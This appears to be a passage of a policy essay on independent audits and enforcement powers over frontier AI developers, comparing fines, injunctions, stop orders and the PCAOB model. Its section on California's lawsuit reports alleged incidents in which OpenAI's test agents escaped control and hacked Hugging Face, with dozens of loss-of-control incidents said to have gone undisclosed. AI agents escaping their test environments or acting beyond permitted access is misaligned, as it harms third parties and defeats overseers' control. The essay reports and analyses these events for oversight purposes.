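Honest evaluators with good access can still disagree about what the evidence means, because there is no agreed method of measurement. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. A figure of 2.9 would alarm most people, but 1.1 is barely a change. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

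An audit may also examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change much. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit report. The law gave employers a lot of freedom to decide whether it covered their tools.

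METR's work covers the causes of risk fairly well, since it has looked at agents inside companies as well as finished products. It covers everyday harms less well, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm, because it concentrates on catastrophes. The risk that its work will protect companies comes mostly from readers who mistake a narrow test for general approval. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. It stated it hadn't set out to verify compliance with any of the company's thresholds or to judge whether the model was well behaved. A customer who heard only that METR had tested the model would probably assume it had done both.

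### Finding the people

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because no one else can audit that role's work. By that standard, METR's team of six at Anthropic is tiny. Putting even six auditors inside each of ten developers would take 60 people, and most people who could do the job well can earn far more building models.

Funding the audits is a smaller problem than training enough auditors, which will take longer. If an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, auditing ten developers would cost $50 million, less than METR alone raised in commitments in six months. Developers also want the same experts for their own purposes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists extra expertise and capacity among the reasons to bring in outside assessors. Assessors who help developers finish their tests have less time to check the developers' claims.

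Consortia would help because a specialist such as a virologist could work on several audits a year, while a lead auditor stayed with one company and learned how it worked. AI agents can do some of the reading, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation, but Charnock and colleagues describe the agents used there as often unreliable.

### Keeping the secrets in

Developers have good reason to worry that each outsider with deep access could leak a training method or lose a password, and that a thief who stole a model's weights could run the model without safeguards. But on-site access, though the most intrusive form, may also be the safest, because an evaluator working in the developer's office on the developer's computer doesn't have to send credentials over the internet.

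Other industries already let outsiders inspect confidential systems while protecting the information in them. Banks give European Central Bank inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts may read the other side's source code on a secured computer but can't take a copy away. Evaluators might still overhear confidential information, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before they can join a competitor. A developer's own engineers can often move straight to a rival, so an evaluator bound by strict enough rules could pose less risk than they do.

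Software may eventually let outside evaluators test a model without either they or the developer revealing their secrets. OpenMined, a non-profit, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on a system that runs an evaluator's private tests on a developer's private model inside protected hardware. The evaluator doesn't see the model's weights, and the developer doesn't see the tests, so it can't train the model to pass them. So far they have tried this only on small systems that no customer uses.

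Charnock and colleagues mention one protection that would go too far, an exit clause that could let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings came out. This would keep the company's secrets safe, but it could also let the company suppress the most important findings.

### Six releases a year

Anthropic released major models at least six times in 2026, or roughly once every two months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, Mythos Preview went to selected organisations in April, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out three weeks apart in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out in November.

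A yearly audit like the one Illinois will require would have had to cover all six releases, and a half-yearly assessment like the FRONTIER Act's would have covered about three. If the first half-yearly report had come out at the end of June, Opus 4.6 would have been in use for more than four months, and Anthropic would already have released stronger models. Even METR's eleven-week study spanned two releases.

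Tests before release can keep up with releases only because they are short. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which it supplemented with ten days of access to the model. A longer test would require the developer to delay the launch or give evaluators earlier access, and earlier access would not lose it any sales.

A yearly audit can still reasonably cover things that change slowly, which probably include whether safety staff can stop a launch. Brundage and colleagues would combine such audits with extra checks after a big release or an accident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would expire when they changed. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside the company all the time and publish at least every three months. If METR is right about how much Anthropic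 has sped up, a yearly audit now covers about as much progress as one every two years would have covered before.

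## What an overseer can do when a developer refuses

Even an evaluator who sees everything in time can't make a developer act on the findings. Suppose a non-profit finds that a company is breaking its own safety framework and tells the chief executive, who disagrees and launches the model anyway. The fifth premise in the case for independent oversight is that somebody can then make the company reverse its decision. The table lists the possible consequences from weakest to strongest.

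| Consequence | What a non-profit can do alone | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Publish its findings, unless it has agreed not to | Customers, staff or politicians have to care |
| Withheld certificate | Refuse to certify the company | Somebody has to insist on the certificate |
| Lost contracts or insurance | Warn customers and insurers | The customers and insurers |
| Lawsuit by an attorney general | Send evidence | The attorney general |
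| Fine | Send evidence | A regulator or a court |
| Order to stop | Send evidence | A government or a court |

### When publicity works

Bad publicity has changed developers' conduct a few times. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Sam Altman apologised within days, and OpenAI soon released most former employees from the promise, though no regulator had told it to. But OpenAI gave up very little by dropping the promise, and keeping it would have put off the engineers it was trying to hire.

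In January 2026, xAI restricted its chatbot Grok after an outcry over users making sexualised images of real people with it. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation, so the restriction can't be attributed to publicity alone.

Publicity has been much less effective when promises are expensive to keep. The Future of Life Institute criticised four developers for weakening or dropping their pledges to pause, and none of them seems to have restored its pledge since.

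### Certificates and contracts

A certificate matters only if somebody insists on it. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which American fire insurers backed in the 1890s, tested electrical goods as a non-profit for more than a century. No general law requires a UL mark on a toaster, but big shops are reluctant to stock toasters without one, and many local codes require electrical equipment to be tested by a recognised laboratory. Brundage hopes that insurers and business customers will likewise insist on AI audits.

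This would be harder to arrange for AI. A shop can replace an untested toaster with another brand, but a bank that has built its software around one developer's model has few alternatives and would need months to switch. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue can go without insurance unless a law requires it. The US government could refuse to buy uncertified models, but it has penalised Anthropic for resisting some military uses.

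A contract could give a non-profit more power over a developer. Suppose a developer agreed to delay any launch by 30 days if METR objected. If the developer broke the agreement, METR could sue, but it would struggle to show that it had lost money, and American courts generally won't enforce a clause whose only purpose is to punish. METR would therefore have to persuade a judge to order the delay. The closest example is Meta's agreement to obey the Oversight Board, and no frontier developer appears to have signed a similar agreement about a launch.

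### Attorneys general

States have mostly pursued developers under consumer laws much older than the AI industry. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally over ChatGPT's effects on its users, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and other users (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

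After the Hugging Face hack, fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it surrender profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each one.

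The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses OpenAI's public assurances that it tested models under strict control as part of the case against the company. It alleges that, weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

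If Bonta wins, a voluntary promise could become enforceable once a company has used it to reassure customers. A non-profit that documents broken promises would then gather evidence for fifty attorneys general. But developers would have a reason to promise less, because a company that says nothing about its monitoring can't mislead anyone about it. Laws that require developers to publish a safety framework limit this problem, though a developer can still write a vague framework.

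OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and cooperated constructively with the attorney general. Bonta disputes its account of that cooperation. OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, Xinhua reports, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state's subpoenas had produced mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

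METR and Redwood Research had no subpoena power, yet they had spent six days at OpenAI and read records of what the agents did. If the complaint is accurate, a voluntary request got outsiders more access than a legal demand did, at least in the first few months. But OpenAI chose how much to show them, and they couldn't force it to show the rest, while California can ask a judge to order it.

A non-profit usually can't bring such a case itself. Until 2004, anyone could sue on the public's behalf under California's unfair competition law, but voters then limited private suits to people who had lost money or property.

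### The first accusations under the AI laws

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under California's SB 53, but a non-profit made the first prominent accusation under it. In February 2026 the Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI read the framework differently and told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". No penalty seems to have followed. The dispute was over what OpenAI's own wording meant. Even when the law makes a framework binding, the company has an advantage because it wrote the text.

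The state said the Hugging Face hack fell below the law's reporting threshold, which had been lower in an earlier draft. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and in the same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum penalties in New York's RAISE Act fell similarly, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

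New York's law and Illinois's audit rule haven't taken effect yet, and the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months. Nobody appears to have paid a fine under any of these laws.

### What the fines are worth

The state figures below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and those for the FRONTIER Act come from the bill as introduced in the House of Representatives. The third column applies each maximum to a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $5.7 million an hour.

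| Law | Maximum fine | For a $50 billion company | Who enforces it | Can anyone order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes' revenue | State attorney general | Not under this law |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 11 minutes' revenue, then half an hour's | State attorney general | Not under this law |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 11 minutes' revenue, then half an hour's | State attorney general | Not under this law |
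| FRONTIER Act, main safety duties (proposed) | $1 million per violation per day | About 0.7% of revenue if one violation lasts all year | US attorney general, or state ones who opt in | A court can order the company to comply |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders (proposed) | $10 million per violation per day; prison for wilful violations | About 7.3% of revenue if one violation lasts all year | Commerce Secretary and US attorney general | Yes |
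| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue | European Commission | Yes, within the EU |

In the race between companies A and B, a fine deterred an early release only if it exceeded what the company gained by going first. Suppose the company with $50 billion in annual revenue gains $1.25 billion, or 10 per cent of three months' revenue, by releasing a model three months early. A $3 million fine is less than a four-hundredth of that gain. Under the FRONTIER Act, one violation that lasted 90 days would cost $90 million. Only the European fine, at $1.5 billion, exceeds the gain, and it would deter the company only if the company thought the chance of paying it was above 83 per cent ($1.25 billion ÷ $1.5 billion).

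The American fines look like amounts legislators picked for ordinary companies. They could hurt a start-up, but for a leading developer they are more like a routine business expense.

### When a small fine is enough

Some duties cost less to meet than the fine for ignoring them. A company that could write and publish a missing safety report for $50,000 has no financial reason to risk a $1 million fine by withholding it. Small fines are therefore much better at enforcing disclosure than at delaying a launch.

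Penalties charged per violation can also add up. The $2,500 that California is seeking for each of OpenAI's violations is less than two seconds' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but the total depends on how a judge counts violations. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the court counted a huge number of separate misleading communications. An appeals court reduced the total to $302 million. If an AI developer gave a false assurance to a million customers and a judge counted each customer as one violation, the maximum penalty at $2,500 each would be $2.5 billion. California's old consumer law could therefore cost a developer far more than its new AI law.

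An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can matter more than the fine that comes with it. A company that ignores an injunction is in contempt of court, and the judge can raise the daily fine until the company obeys, or jail the people responsible. Bonta is asking for an injunction. If the court ordered OpenAI to isolate its test environments from the internet, the company couldn't just pay a fine for each further breach and carry on.

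A court's finding also carries more weight with the public than a watchdog's. Chief executives can dismiss a critical report as the work of activists, but if a court rules that a developer lied about security, a bank's lawyers will read the judgment and other people with claims against the company will quote it. Such judgments work best where customers can switch to another developer, so they work badly if every large developer has a similar one against it.

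### Ordering a developer to stop

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so a court could decide that the term covers a danger that exists today even if the disaster might be years away.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there isn't time. The company can request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold one and decide. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. The order also covers modified versions of the model and, usually, new models that the company trains largely on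 its outputs.

No court could review a provisional order while it was in force, except on constitutional grounds, so a developer could lose a model for six weeks because of a mistake by the Secretary. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

The fine for continuing to sell a banned model is $10 million a day. If the model brings in half the revenue of the $50 billion company, it earns about $68 million a day, so the fine alone would leave the company better off disobeying. The stronger deterrents are an injunction, which a court must issue if the government shows a violation, and prison, which executives can't pass on to shareholders. Anyone who wilfully breaks the order, or directs others to, faces up to 10 years.

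Under the bill, a licensed verifier would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but it couldn't stop the developer itself. The alert is probably the most pressure a non-profit could apply without legal power of its own, because an official who did nothing about the warning would have to explain why after a disaster.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under it, the Commerce Department couldn't have used export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 for that reason. The department could still restrict a model by citing another reason, such as ordinary trade policy, so the protection depends on courts being willing to examine whether the stated reason is the real one.

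The European Commission can tell a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, or withdraw or recall it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of turnover for refusing to hand over documents or let officials evaluate a model. If the fine were small, a developer that expected a bad finding might choose to pay it and block the inspection.

### Can a private body hold these powers?

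Congress could try to give a non-profit the power to fine developers or stop models directly. An obstacle is the private nondelegation doctrine, which says Congress can't hand government power to private parties without official supervision. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission decided whether to approve them.

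Thomas builds on that distinction. An industry-funded regulator (SRO) for AI could write rules, but they would take effect only if a government agency approved them. Some courts also want the agency to be able to rewrite the rules, and Thomas would let it do so within limits.

Enforcement is more difficult, because a punishment can do its damage before a government official reviews it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI regulator that ordered a popular model offline overnight would face a similar objection. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to regulate horse racing. One appeals court held that its enforcement powers were unconstitutional, others upheld them, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider.

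Writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, Morgan (2026) makes a different argument in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, that FINRA is unconstitutional and an AI version would be too. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president appoints the most senior officials who wield significant federal power, with the Senate's consent, and Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint the rest. Morgan objects that FINRA's officials enforce federal law without any such appointment. The foundation has made this argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

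Thomas's reply about agency approval doesn't answer this objection, because approving a rule doesn't appoint the person who enforces it. The better reply is that courts have generally treated FINRA as a private body whose decisions the SEC can overturn, so its staff aren't federal officers. That reply gets weaker the more an AI body can do on its own. A non-profit that tests models and reports to an agency is fairly safe from both objections, but one that can fine Google $1 billion without anyone's approval is vulnerable to them.

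The Appointments Clause applies only to federal power, so a state has more freedom here, subject to its own constitution. California's ASSURE Act still takes the safer course of having evaluators inspect and a state office give the orders.

### The auditor of auditors

The closest precedent for a non-profit with legal force is the PCAOB, the American audit regulator that Brundage and colleagues want to copy for AI. It was created in response to the collapse of Enron, an American energy company that had hidden huge debts in partnerships it controlled and went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from the company the previous year, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen employees had also shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in.

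Accountants had largely policed themselves until then. The big firms reviewed one another's work, and Deloitte had just given Andersen a favourable review. When the telecoms company WorldCom also failed after a huge accounting fraud, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, with three votes against it in the House and none in the Senate. The Act created the PCAOB as a private non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC.

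The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. Most of the money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, with larger companies paying more. Audit firms contribute very little, so a firm that dislikes an inspection can't threaten to withhold funding for the next one.

An accounting firm can't audit a listed American company without registering with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board writes auditing standards, which need the SEC's approval. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and can demand documents and testimony. It can fine firms, bar individuals and cancel a registration, though the firm can appeal to the SEC. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after hundreds of staff had cheated on training exams.

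The PCAOB shows that a non-profit can have compulsory funding, a right of entry and the power to end a firm's business. But its inspectors come from the same profession as the people they inspect, and this has caused problems. Around 2015, KPMG began hiring people from the board, and some of them obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case in 2019. An AI overseer would recruit from an even smaller group of experts.

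A small accounting firm and a campaign group challenged the PCAOB's constitutionality, and the Supreme Court decided the case in 2010. Both sides agreed that the PCAOB was part of the government for constitutional purposes, whatever the Act called it. The SEC could remove the PCAOB's members only for serious misconduct, and the Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for a good reason. By five votes to four, the justices held that these two layers of protection gave the president too little control. They struck down the PCAOB members' protection but left the rest of the PCAOB intact. They also held that the SEC could lawfully appoint the members, so Morgan's objection to FINRA does not apply to the PCAOB.

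Since then the SEC has been able to dismiss board members at will. It removed the chair in 2021, soon after President Biden took office, and the next chair left in July 2025 at the request of Trump's SEC chairman. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate parliamentarian kept that measure out of the final bill. The board survived with a smaller budget for 2026, and the SEC appointed a new chair and three other new members early that year.

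Thomas hopes the board of an AI regulator would be "beyond presidential removal power" because it would be a private non-profit. The PCAOB is also a private non-profit, but that didn't protect its members from removal. Thomas's board would mostly choose its own members, which makes it easier to describe as private but exposes it to Morgan's argument. If Congress fixed that by having officials appoint the board, those officials would probably be able to dismiss it. Thomas also writes that, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. A president who wanted a dangerous model approved could then replace the supervising agency's leaders until one was willing to replace the board.
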